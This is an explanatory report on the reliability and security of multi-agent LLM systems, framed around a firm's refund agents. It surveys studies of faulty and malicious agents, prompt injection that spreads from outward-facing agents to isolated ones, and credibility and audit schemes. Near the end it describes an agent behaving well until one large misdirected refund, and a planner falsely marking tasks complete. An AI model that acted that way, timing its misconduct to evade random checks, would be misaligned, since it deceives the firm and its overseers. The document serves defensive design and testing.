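Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent could read the regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator merged their findings. Planning in Minecraft, however, has to happen in order. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. The orchestrated team assigned the recipe, inventory and crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting needed its own agent.

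Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. This was their most robust result, although the command-line tasks show that adding agents doesn't always help when a single agent does poorly. Newer models will exceed 45% on more kinds of tasks, so accuracy alone will justify a team less often. The software and command-line results are rough because each configuration attempted only 20 of these tasks.

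The firm's refund process looks more like the Minecraft wall than the financial report, because someone has to identify the customer, then work out the amount, then pay. A mediator in front of Payments probably won't make ordinary refunds more accurate. Its value is in stopping the rare bad payment, which Kim and colleagues didn't measure in any of these benchmarks because they planted no bad agent in the teams.

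### One faulty agent, placed on purpose

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) deliberately planted a faulty agent. Their experiments date from 2024 and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but people still cite them for the claim that hierarchies are the safest arrangement.

One study tested six existing agent systems, two for each of three structures: chains, flat teams in which agents talk back and forth as equals, and hierarchies. Each system had one faulty agent. In some runs, that agent's instructions were rewritten so that it would make errors that were hard to spot. In others, its messages were intercepted and about a fifth of the lines were corrupted. The systems wrote code, solved trick arithmetic problems, translated sentences and judged the quality of texts. Performance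 fell by 23.7% in the chains, 10.5% in the flat teams and 5.5% in the hierarchies.

Hierarchy itself may not have made the difference. With only two systems per structure, a quirk of one system could look like an effect of the structure. One of the two chains and one of the two flat teams did only coding, the task that suffered most from errors, while both hierarchies did all four tasks. The paper's conclusion also gives larger drops for the hierarchies, 9.2% and 12.1%, without explaining why they differ from the 5.5%. Huang and colleagues credit a higher-level agent that sees several answers to the same question. An orchestrator that sends each job to one worker and forwards the result lacks that advantage.

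The position of the faulty agent mattered too. In two of the systems, the score on programming problems fell further when the agent that gave the instructions was faulty than when the agent that wrote the code was (to 25.3 instead of 29.3 in one system, and to 22.0 instead of 26.8 in the other). Kim and colleagues found that on web research, a strong model helped more as a worker than as the orchestrator, which seems to point the other way. Both results can be true, because good workers can still do well under a mediocre orchestrator if it hands out sensible tasks, but an orchestrator that hands out wrong tasks misdirects all of them.

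Huang and colleagues then tried two remedies. An "inspector" was an extra agent that intercepted, checked and corrected every message, which makes it a mediator for messages. A "challenger" was an added instruction telling each agent to question what it received. A three-agent coding chain scored 76.2 without faults and 43.3 when the coder's instructions were sabotaged. The challenger raised the score to 70.7, the inspector to 74.4, and both together to 75.0, which is the basis for the paper's claim to recover up to 96.4% of the loss. When the researchers corrupted the messages directly, the score fell to 40.9. The inspector alone raised it to 67.7, and the challenger to 72.0.

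A plain instruction to be sceptical therefore gave much of the protection that the inspector did. But code is easy to check, because any agent that can program can reread a function and see whether it does its job. Even so, agents in all six systems could overlook a bug if a comment beside it claimed that someone had already fixed it. A note in the firm's store saying "confirmed by phone" could mislead Payments in the same way, and Payments has no code to reread to check the claim.

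Later work doesn't support a simple ranking of arrangements. Kim and colleagues tested newer models without planting faults, and the all-to-all team (47.7%) and the star (46.3%) did about equally well on average. When outsiders attack, the ranking can reverse.

### Six bad agents out of seven

Computer scientists have long studied how a group can reach agreement when some members lie. They call an unreliable member Byzantine if it can behave in any way at all, including telling different members different things. The classical bound goes back to a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. To guarantee agreement despite $f$ Byzantine members, a group needs at least

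$$n \geq 3f + 1$$

members, unless they can sign their messages so that nobody can alter them in passing.

A group of three shows why. Suppose the Planner, Intake and Payments have to agree on whether a customer confirmed a new account by phone, and only Intake took the call. Intake tells the Planner that the customer confirmed it, but Payments tells the Planner that Intake said the opposite. The Planner can't tell whether Intake told them different things or Payments is misreporting what Intake said. If a fourth agent has also heard from Intake, the honest agents can compare reports and agree on an answer. By the same formula, tolerating two liars takes seven agents, and tolerating six takes 19.

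Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) nevertheless reported in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that teams of seven LLM agents kept working even when six members were malicious. One test of whether this breaks the bound is whether an honest agent could have worked out the answer alone.

On the mathematics questions, an agent could work out the answer itself. One question describes a garden with ten yellow flowers, 80% more purple ones, and a quarter as many green ones as yellow and purple together, and asks for the total. An agent that can do the arithmetic gets 35, whatever answers six other agents give. It doesn't need their agreement, so the problem that the bound describes doesn't arise.

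The "malicious" agents in these tests were GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model that had the same instructions as the honest agent, GPT-4o mini, and wasn't told to lie. Zheng and colleagues had picked ten questions per task on which the stronger model did well and the weaker one poorly. Even so, between 62.9% and 71.4% of all first answers to the mathematics questions were correct, depending on the arrangement. The one honest agent among the seven could contribute at most 14.3 percentage points, so the six "malicious" agents must have been right at least 57% of the time.

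The same teams were much less consistent on a task with no sum to check, in which agents had to respond appropriately to harmless requests that sound dangerous. The team with six weak agents got 90% right in a star with the strong agent at the centre, 10% in a star with a weak agent at the centre, and 20% in a chain.

Zheng and colleagues then proposed a method in which agents adopt the answers of more confident neighbours. In one version, each agent states its confidence. In the other, a small classifier estimates it from the model's internal activity. The second version found the right answer every time, in every arrangement, even when six of the seven agents were wrong. But it requires access to the internals of every agent's model, and the wrong agents in these tests did not try to appear confident.

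*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) retested the method with agents that gave wrong answers and claimed full confidence, and the method failed badly. In one test, four honest agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol worked on competition mathematics with three adversaries. The honest agents got every problem right on their own, but only 10% right after exchanging answers and confidence scores.

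The alternative that Lee and colleagues propose ignores what a sender says about itself. It works in rounds:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer.
2. It reads its neighbours' answers and scores each of them itself.
3. It discards the lowest-scoring answers, up to a fixed number $F$, but only those that score below its own.
4. It revises its answer in the light of the rest, and the next round begins.

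The network needs enough connections for this to work, because an agent with only $F$ neighbours might ignore all of them. Lee and colleagues therefore require the network to be $(F+1)$-robust, which means that for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least $F+1$ neighbours outside that group. Information from at least one agent can then still reach all the others after every agent has ignored up to $F$ neighbours, though that information may be wrong.

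With this method, the honest agents in the GPT-5.6 Sol test ended at 93%, far better than 10% but worse than the 100% they had before communicating. Exchanging answers helped more where honest agents differed in ability. In a test on 500 mathematics problems with smaller models and one adversary, the weaker honest agents went from 43% to 60% in one arrangement, and the stronger ones from 68% to 71%. The method also takes many more model calls. Seven agents that each answer once make seven calls, while six rounds of this procedure take 91.

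Here too, the agents can tolerate more adversaries than the classical bound allows (three out of seven) because they can judge the answers themselves. Lee and colleagues restrict their method to questions whose answers can be verified objectively. They warn that an agent confident in its own mistake may score the correct answers low and discard them. They tested only one kind of adversary and only networks of seven and nine agents, without tools.

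The firm can apply the same test to each field in its store. The payments agent can get the size of a refund right even if many other agents are wrong, because it can recompute the amount. For facts it has to look up, such as account numbers, more agents add no protection if they all got the information from the same entry.

### Arrangements built to tolerate failure

Designers can also look for an arrangement that holds up well when agents fail at random. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, had agents discuss a question over several rounds. In each round, every agent gave a random answer with probability $p$. They measured a team's resilience by how much of its normal accuracy it kept as $p$ rose from 0 to 1:

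$$R = \frac{1}{F(0)} \int_0^1 F(p)\, dp$$

Here $F(p)$ is the team's accuracy at error rate $p$. A score of 0.8 means the team's accuracy, averaged over all error rates, was 80% of its accuracy without errors. Because the formula divides by the accuracy without errors, a mediocre team can score well if errors reduce its accuracy only slightly.

In tests on 30 random networks, resilience generally rose with the numbers of agents and links, and so did the cost. Zhou and colleagues therefore fixed both numbers and trained a language model to propose better networks. They then rewrote each agent's instructions using examples of when its neighbours had corrected or misled it.

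On hard mathematics problems with ten agents and ten links, teams using the new network design and instructions scored 0.813, compared with 0.785 for the best of four earlier methods. With 20 agents and 60 links, the gap nearly disappeared, at 0.853 against 0.846. Careful design therefore seems to matter most when links are scarce. In the ten-agent case, the new network had no centre and gave every agent the same number of links, while two of the earlier methods left some agents with no connection to the rest. The new instructions, which told agents to be wary of misleading answers from others, also contributed to the improvement. Removing either the instructions or the network design lowered the scores.

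These results apply to faulty agents more than to compromised ones. Ten agents that answer a mathematics problem at random will rarely give the same wrong answer, so two or three correct agents can decide the vote. An attacker's agents would all name the same account number, and honest agents that had all read the same false record might do the same.

### Attacks that start at the edge

Payments reads only the store. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether outsiders can still reach an agent isolated in a similar way, using three agent frameworks. The researchers planted text on web pages or in files that an outward-facing agent would read. Their target was an agent further inside, which took no input from users or the web but could change files and run commands. The attack succeeded if the inner agent carried out the attacker's chosen action, which was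 harmless but irrelevant in half of the configurations and damaging in the other half.

They tried five arrangements with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, and ran each configuration 50 times. The attack succeeded in 40% to 78% of runs, depending on the configuration. Averaging the reported rates for each arrangement gives the following:

| Arrangement | Average success of the attack |
| --- | --- |
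| Star | 64% |
| Tree | 61% |
| Ring (a chain that closes into a loop) | 57% |
| Chain | 54% |
| All-to-all | 51% |

The star and the tree did worst, although they should have been the safest by Huang and colleagues' ranking. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the hub, which relays an instruction to the target with little loss, whereas in a chain or a mesh more agents rephrase or filter it on the way. The two studies are compatible if the outcome depends on whether the hub compares messages or only forwards them. A hub that sees several answers to one question can reject one that disagrees with the rest, but a hub that turns incoming reports into tasks, as the firm's Planner does, gives an outsider's text the authority of an internal order.

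No arrangement was safe, however, and the choice of model mattered slightly more than the arrangement. Across all five arrangements, the attack worked in about 66% of runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 50% with GPT-4o. All three models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

The attack worked far less often when the attackers didn't know how the agents were arranged. But they could reconstruct the arrangement quite accurately from the system's visible answers, so a firm gains little by keeping it secret. Liang and colleagues also built a prototype defence that tracks trust between agents and tries to contain suspicious content before it spreads. In tests on one framework with GPT-4o, it blocked 94.8% of the attacks.

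The attacks succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios across two applications that people actually use, one for research and one for financial trading. Each scenario allowed up to ten rounds of refinement, so this isn't the success rate of a single attempt. In two of the three failures, the planted content ended up in an output file that no agent read again, so it went no further. A shared store removes that protection because it is designed for agents to read each other's output.

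In the remaining failure, the outward-facing agent took in mostly numbers, such as share prices, and the software formatted them into a table before other agents saw them, so hardly any of the planted text got through. The firm could similarly limit what Intake passes to Payments to a customer number, an account number and a date. This would block an instruction hidden in an email, but it wouldn't block a fraudster's account number.

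## Measuring how far each agent can be relied on

To decide which of its four agents need checking, the firm has to know how often each one makes mistakes, and on which tasks. A single score per agent hides the differences between tasks. Research scores 97% on postal addresses and 80% on company owners, and the average of 88.5% is accurate for neither. It makes more sense to measure each operation, meaning one agent doing one kind of thing to one kind of item, such as Intake changing a phone number.

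### Testing one operation at a time

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the operations that each agent carries out on the shared store.
2. For each operation, collect cases from real work where the firm already knows the right outcome.
3. Run the agent on these cases and compare what it writes with what it should have written.
4. Record every failure and the harm it would have done, and estimate a failure rate from the count.
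5. Find out whether outsiders can influence what the agent reads during the operation, and adjust the rating if they can.

The firm could borrow methods for its test runs from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on GAIA and on τ-bench, which simulates a customer service desk where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Most models coped well with broken tools and new formats, but many did worse when only the request's wording changed. A firm that tests Intake on one tidy template email would therefore learn little about how it handles real customers.

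Running each case several times also shows whether the failures are predictable. Rabanser and colleagues measure this as

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent solved task $t$. Take two agents that both succeed 80% of the time. One always solves the same four tasks out of five and never the fifth, so it scores 1. The other solves every task in four runs out of five and scores only 0.36. The firm can give the first agent's weak task to someone else, but it can't tell when the second agent will slip. Consistency was low for all the models, and on GAIA their overall reliability barely improved over 24 months of releases.

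Repeated runs of the same case should not be counted as independent trials, though. Sixty cases run five times each make 300 runs, but if the agent does the same thing on every run of a case, the firm learns no more than it would from running each case once.

The procedure uses cases with known outcomes because a model marking the tests may share the agent's mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models grading other models overrated those less accurate than themselves. When the grader and the graded model had picked the same wrong answer, the grader marked it as right.

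An agent's record should include how much harm its failures cause, because most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic (*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, 2026). Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability of a violation by its average severity, but they keep the result out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the rest.

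### What a count of failures implies

Suppose the Planner posts the wrong task in 2 of 100 test cases. The obvious estimate is 2%, but the same reasoning would give an agent with no failures in ten cases a failure rate of zero, which nobody should believe. A common remedy is to start from a uniform prior, meaning that before the test the firm considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After $f$ failures in $n$ trials, the expected failure rate is then

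$$\frac{f+1}{n+2}$$

For the Planner this is 3/102, or about 2.9%. An agent with no failures in ten cases gets 1/12, or 8.3%.

The firm should also ask how bad the true rate could be. With the same prior, there is a 95% chance that the Planner's true failure rate is below 6.1%. If an agent has made no mistakes at all, the calculation is simple. An agent with failure rate $p$ gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

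$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A perfect record over 300 trials is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%. If the firm pays a thousand refunds a month, that could mean ten wrong payments. To show that the rate is below about 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. The 60 cases run five times each might only show that the rate is below about 5%.

These figures hold only as long as the agent and its work stay the same. If the firm changes the model or the instructions, or if customers start writing in another language, the firm should start a new count.

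### Agents that fail together

A firm that can't afford 3,000 trials might have a second agent repeat the first one's work. If each agent fails 5% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail on the same case only 0.25% of the time. With correlation $\rho$ between their failures, the probability is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p)$$

At a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible for two agents built on one model, the probability that both fail is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%. This is roughly ten times what it would be if their failures were independent. When the first agent fails, the second also fails more than half the time, instead of one time in twenty.

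Using models from different companies helps only to a limited extent, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched that of a majority of 100 human annotators. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, and was only slightly higher for pairs from the same family than for other pairs. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

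Kohli converts the average correlation $\bar{\phi}$ among $k$ judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

The panel of nine judges got 72.0% of the answers right, almost the same as the best single judge, which got 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have got about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent, so a firm can't treat unanimous agreement among agents as proof. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never make the panel equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent judges.

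*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* gives a formula that roughly reproduces the panel's result. According to *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a majority of correlated voters, each right with probability $p$, is right with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{p - 1/2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_{\text{eff}}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Kohli's judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the formula gives 71%. The match is partly luck, because the formula assumes two possible answers and Kohli's questions had three.

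People disagree on the answers to many of Kohli's questions, and correlations may be different for account numbers and addresses. But Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same tendency on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing both agents with more accurate ones may therefore reduce failures but increase the share that the agents have in common.

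It may be possible to pick a second agent whose mistakes differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a signal in how models write. They compressed pairs of responses from 38 models, first separately and then together. If $C(x)$ is the compressed length of text $x$, the distance between two texts is

$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

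Two texts that compress to 100 bytes each and 150 bytes together have a distance of 0.5. The more patterns they share, the smaller the distance. After correcting for how often each character occurs, Tieman and Markou checked whether distant models also failed differently on ten other benchmarks. Shared failure, measured on a scale where 0 means no more than chance, was 0.167 for pairs in the closest band and 0.086 for pairs in the most distant band. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference.

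The link is modest, and they tested bare models without memory or tools, though they argue for comparing whole agents, including their instructions, memory and tools.

The firm can run a particular pair of agents on the same cases and count how often both fail. In 1,000 cases, two independent agents that each fail 5% of the time should fail together two or three times. If their failures had a correlation of 0.5, they would fail together about 26 times.

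### Weighing agents that disagree

Failure rates also help when agents contradict each other. Suppose one agent reports that a customer has moved, and two others report that she hasn't. The first is right 90% of the time on such questions and the others 60%. A majority vote would side with the two weaker agents. If their errors are independent, however, Bayes' theorem gives each report a weight equal to the logarithm of the agent's odds of being right:

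$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The 90% agent has a weight of 2.20 and each 60% agent 0.41. The total is 2.20 − 0.41 − 0.41, or about 1.39, which means odds of four to one that the customer has moved. Outweighing the 90% agent would take six independent 60% agents. An agent that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question has a weight of zero, so the firm can ignore it.

This calculation starts by treating both answers as equally likely, which they often aren't. If only 1% of customers move in a given month, the starting odds add −4.60 to the total, and the probability that this customer has moved is only about 4%, even with the good agent's report. Unusual changes therefore need better evidence than routine ones, even from a reliable agent.

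Shared errors are harder to fix with weights. If the two weaker agents both copied the old address from one note, they should count as one report. When Kohli weighted the nine judges by accuracy, the panel's score rose from 72.0% to 72.2%. The judges were about equally accurate, so favouring some of them could gain little, and these weights don't correct mistakes that several judges share.

### Reputation from past behavior

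A system can update its ratings as the agents work instead of relying on a test before deployment. This idea predates language models. *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (Marsh, 1994) developed a formal account of trust that a designer could build into an artificial agent, so that the agent could base decisions on it. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) used the beta distribution to rate parties in electronic commerce, and the formula for the Planner's 2.9% comes from the same distribution. In the general scheme that Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd describe, the parties to a transaction rate each other, and the combined ratings help others decide whether to deal with them.

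Such a score is only as reliable as the ratings used to calculate it. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* points out that people may rate strategically. It cites research on eBay, where ratings were almost always positive and buyers and sellers appeared to return favours and retaliate.

The trust a language model says it has in another can be a poor guide to how it behaves. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, tried to build trust between two copies of the same model, for instance through a few rounds of friendly conversation. They then gave one copy a questionnaire that psychologists use for close relationships, and separately tested how much money it would invest with the other copy and how easily the other could persuade it. The three models tested, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, all became easier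 to persuade, even when the arguments stayed the same. But the trust they stated had little correlation with their behavior, or a strongly negative one. The firm should therefore count how often Research was right instead of asking the Planner how far it trusts Research.

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, automated the counting for teams of language models. Every agent starts with a score of, say, 0.5. After each question, a judge model gives the team's answer a reward $r$ between −1 and 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to that answer. The new score is

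$$\text{score}_{\text{new}} = \text{score}_{\text{old}} \times (1 + \eta \times \text{contribution} \times r)$$

where $\eta$ controls how fast scores change. With $\eta = 0.2$ and a reward of −1, an agent that contributed 0.5 to the bad answer drops from 0.50 to 0.45, and one that contributed 0.1 drops only to 0.49. A coordinating model sees the scores when it combines the next set of answers. The agents themselves never see the contribution figures, so that they can't play to them.

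In the main tests, three of the five agents had instructions to introduce subtle errors. Ebrahimi and colleagues used three small models and compared the coordinator with an identical one that didn't see the scores. The scores usually improved accuracy. With Qwen2.5 on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 65% to 75.5%, and the largest gain was 51 percentage points. In one case, with Mistral on research questions, accuracy fell by 7 points.

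The scheme depends heavily on its judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5's accuracy on school mathematics dropped by 54%. Even with the better judge, a plain majority vote beat the credibility scores on that benchmark. Most of the team was trying to mislead, but the bad agents sometimes switched to the right answer after talking to the others. Ebrahimi and colleagues also ask whether a firm with a judge strong enough to mark the work reliably might do better to give that judge the work. If a firm has its own confirmed outcomes, such as refunds that customers acknowledged, these are a better source for the scores than any judge model.

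### Agents that ignore the record

Another way to use a track record is to show it to the agents and let them decide whom to believe. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Epistemic Context Learning* that models may take little notice of it. They trained two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, to answer mathematics and programming questions with help from two peer agents. One peer had been right in all five earlier rounds and the other wrong in all five.

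For the test, Zhou, Song and colleagues swapped the peers' behavior so that the one with the perfect record now gave the wrong answer. A model that relied on the record should have followed that peer and become much less accurate. But when the peers showed their reasoning, accuracy changed by at most 5.4 percentage points, and in two of four cases it rose slightly. The models' answers depended mostly on the peers' arguments and little on their past accuracy.

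They weren't good at judging the arguments, either. When both peers gave wrong answers, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 20–49%. These results are consistent with Ahn and Chang's experiment, in which agents deferred to planted records.

Zhou, Song and colleagues' remedy, Epistemic Context Learning, separates the two judgments:

1. The model sees only the earlier rounds and writes a short profile of how reliable each peer is. It can't see the current question, so a persuasive answer can't influence the profile.
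2. The model then sees the profile, the new question and the peers' answers, and gives its own answer.

They also rewarded the small models in training for naming the reliable peer. When the models could see their peers' reasoning, this raised accuracy from 86.5% to 100% on both mathematics and programming. Larger models gained from the two steps without any training. In one test where three of four peers argued for wrong answers, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 84.4% to 97.8% on MMLU-Pro. But on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same model fell from 92.5% to 85% when all the peers were trying to be right. That test had 40 questions, so the drop was three answers.

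In these tests one peer was always reliable, so past behavior was an excellent guide to which peer to believe. When Zhou, Song and colleagues swapped the peers' behavior again, Gemini 3 Flash, now using the profiles, lost more than 40% of its accuracy. The small models had avoided this loss because they did not use the record of past behavior. A system that learns to trust a particular agent becomes more vulnerable if that agent later becomes unreliable, and Zhou, Song and colleagues warn that a trusted peer may become compromised.

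### What a good record leaves open

An injection can change what Intake does for a single request without changing its model or instructions, so the firm could not foresee the change even from a perfect record on ordinary emails.

Averages make this easy to overlook. Suppose Intake gets 0.5% of ordinary emails wrong, at a cost of 20 euros each, and one email in a thousand comes from a fraudster who succeeds half the time and steals 8,400 euros. In a thousand emails, the firm can expect:

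- about five ordinary errors, costing 100 euros in total
- half a successful fraud on average, costing 4,200 euros.

The attacks raise Intake's failure rate only from 0.5% to about 0.55%, but they account for nearly all of the loss. The share of hostile emails can also grow, since a fraudster who succeeds once will write again.

This is why the last step of the procedure is to ask about outside text. For any operation that outsiders can influence, the firm needs a separate rating of the agent's reliability under attack, rather than a few points off its accuracy score. The firm can run attack tests to get this rating, but if few of the attacks succeed, that shows only that the testers' wordings mostly failed, and a fraudster's wording could still work. Without such tests, it is prudent to assume that a determined attacker will succeed.

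A misaligned agent poses a different problem because it can behave well until misbehaving serves its goals. If it wants to misdirect one large refund, it has good reason to handle the small ones perfectly. Credibility scoring could even help such an agent. It would probably have raised the score of Ahn and Chang's malicious agent, which kept the team's answers right while it planted its claims. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their tests and say that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its users didn't intend.

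A good record still puts an upper bound on how often an agent is likely to make ordinary mistakes, or to misbehave in ways it can't time. Suppose the Planner falsely marks 5% of its tasks as complete. If the firm checks 100 completed tasks at random, the chance of finding no false ones is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. This works only if the Planner can't tell which tasks the firm will check, so the firm should pick them after the Planner has finished. Random checks are much less likely to catch rare misconduct. If the Planner cheats on one task in a thousand, 300 checks will miss it 74% of the time.

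### Ratings for the four agents

The firm's records might look like this after a round of tests. The numbers are invented, but the estimates are calculated with the formulas above.

| Agent and operation | Failures in tests | Expected failure rate | 95% upper limit | How outside text reaches it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intake: update contact details | 0 of 300 | 0.3% | 1.0% | Directly, from any email |
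| Research: find a postal address | 3 of 100 | 3.9% | 7.5% | Through archived documents and the store |
| Research: identify a company's owner | 20 of 100 | 20.6% | 27% | Through archived documents and the store |
| Planner: post the right task | 2 of 100 | 2.9% | 6.1% | Through the store |
| Payments: pay the amount and account on record | 1 of 300 | 0.7% | 1.6% | Through the store |

Intake has the best record of the agents but is the most exposed to attack. The firm can expect it to get contact details right at least 99% of the time from ordinary emails, but should assume that an attacker who emails Intake can make it write anything. Research is less exposed, but it is wrong about company owners so often that the firm would want a second source even if no outsider could reach it.

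The firm shouldn't rate the Planner and Payments as reliable under attack just because they never read email. In Liang and colleagues' tests, planted text often reached agents that had no outside input of their own. The firm should also be careful about counting the Planner as a check on Research. If both run on the same model, both may miss a mix-up between two customers named Miller, and the firm won't know how likely that is until it has tested them on the same cases.

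The Payments agent's rating is the easiest to misread. One failure in 300 means the agent almost always pays the account on record. The test didn't cover whether that account belonged to the customer, so a payment to the fraudster's account would have counted as a success.

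## Deciding which agents share directly and which send requests

Whether an agent needs a check depends on how much its mistakes cost as well as how often it makes them. The Research agent is wrong about roughly one company owner in five, but if the firm uses the answer only to address a Christmas card, checking every answer costs more than the mistakes do. The Payments agent errs in fewer than one case in a hundred, but a single error could cost 8,400 euros.

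The firm therefore has to decide operation by operation. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions the agent may take there. Reading and writing also need separate decisions, and read-only access isn't automatically safe. If Payments can read the free-form notes, for example, any text that someone gets into those notes can reach Payments.

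### When a check pays for itself

For ordinary mistakes, the firm can compare the cost of checking with the cost of not checking. The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a finding from the literature.

Suppose an agent gets a share $p$ of its requests wrong, and each failure costs the firm $L$. Without a check, the firm loses $pL$ per request on average. A check costs $c$ each time and catches a share $d$ of the failures, so losses of $(1-d)pL$ remain. It also wrongly refuses a share $f$ of the good requests, and each wrong refusal costs $b$, perhaps because a customer has to wait for his refund. The total with a check is

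$$c + (1-d)\,pL + (1-p)\,f\,b$$

This is less than $pL$, and the firm should mediate, when

$$p\,d\,L > c + (1-p)\,f\,b \quad\text{or, solved for } p,\quad p > \frac{c + fb}{dL + fb}$$

For example, a check might cost 50 cents, catch 80% of failures and wrongly refuse 5% of good requests, with each wrong refusal costing 20 euros. If a failure costs 500 euros, the threshold is 1.50/401, or about 0.37%. Wrong refusals account for one euro of the 1.50, so the firm would gain more from a check that refuses fewer good requests than from a cheaper one.

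With the failure rates from the firm's tests, the same formula shows how expensive a failure must be before this check is worthwhile:

| Operation | Expected failure rate | The check pays if a failure costs more than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research: identify a company's owner | 20.6% | 8 euros |
| Research: find a postal address | 3.9% | 47 euros |
| Planner: post the right task | 2.9% | 63 euros |
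| Payments: pay the amount and account on record | 0.7% | 282 euros |
| Intake: update contact details | 0.3% | 565 euros |

These break-even points depend on how accurately the tests measured failure rates. If Intake's true failure rate is at its upper limit of 1%, its break-even point drops from 565 to 186 euros.

The check also won't perform equally well on every operation. If a second agent on the same model repeats the work, it may catch less than half of the first one's failures, because the two tend to fail together. At $d = 0.475$, the threshold for a 500-euro loss rises from 0.37% to 0.63%. The cost $c$ should include delay and computing, such as the extra turns that Kim and colleagues measured under a central orchestrator.

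The other extreme is a short program that compares an amount with a limit. If it costs one cent, refuses no good requests and catches only 30% of failures, it still pays for itself once the failure rate exceeds about 0.007%. The firm can run this kind of check on every request and save its employees' time for the few where a failure is expensive.

### Why the loss grows in a shared store

In a shared store, $L$ depends on who reads an entry and how long a mistake stays there. A rough formula is

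$$L = R + n \times u \times h \times T$$

where $R$ is the cost of the repair, $n$ the number of agents that use the entry, $u$ how often each uses it per day, $h$ the harm per use and $T$ the number of days until someone notices.

Suppose Research records the wrong deadline for refund claims, and each reply based on it costs the firm 4 euros to correct. If one agent uses the entry once and an employee notices the same day, the loss is 4 euros plus the repair. If four agents each use it once a day for 30 days, the loss is 480 euros plus the repair. Leaving the repair aside, the check saves money in the first case only if Research is wrong more than 36% of the time, while in the second case a failure rate of 0.39% is enough.

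The formula understates the loss when agents base new entries on old ones. If the number of wrong entries grows by 10% a day, one becomes 17 in a month. More wrong entries also take more work to repair.

Finding errors sooner can partly replace a check. If an employee reviews new entries every three days, the 480 euros fall to 48, and the firm could leave an agent unchecked if its failure rate is no more than 3.8%. This works for a wrong deadline but does little for a bank transfer, because the money may be gone within minutes.

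### When someone chooses the worst write

The cost rule multiplies an average failure rate by a typical loss. That is reasonable for a faulty agent, but an attacker will choose the write that does the most damage.

A phone number changed by a fraudster can cost the firm far more than one entered wrongly by mistake. A mistake might cost 20 euros in wasted calls, and Intake rarely makes one, so under the cost rule Intake should update phone numbers directly. But suppose the firm confirms each new bank account by calling the customer. A fraudster can then send two emails, one that changes the customer's phone number and another, a week later, that announces a new account. An employee calls the number on file and reaches the fraudster, who confirms the account, and the firm loses 8,400 euros.

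A check is also less reliable against a fraudster who can keep trying. One that catches 80% of ordinary failures might let through a fifth of the fraudster's attempts. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. The real figure could be higher, because the fraudster can learn from each refusal. An SC World article by a practitioner at Sophos, a security company, cites a study by Nasr and colleagues in which human testers got past all 12 prompt injection defences they tried.

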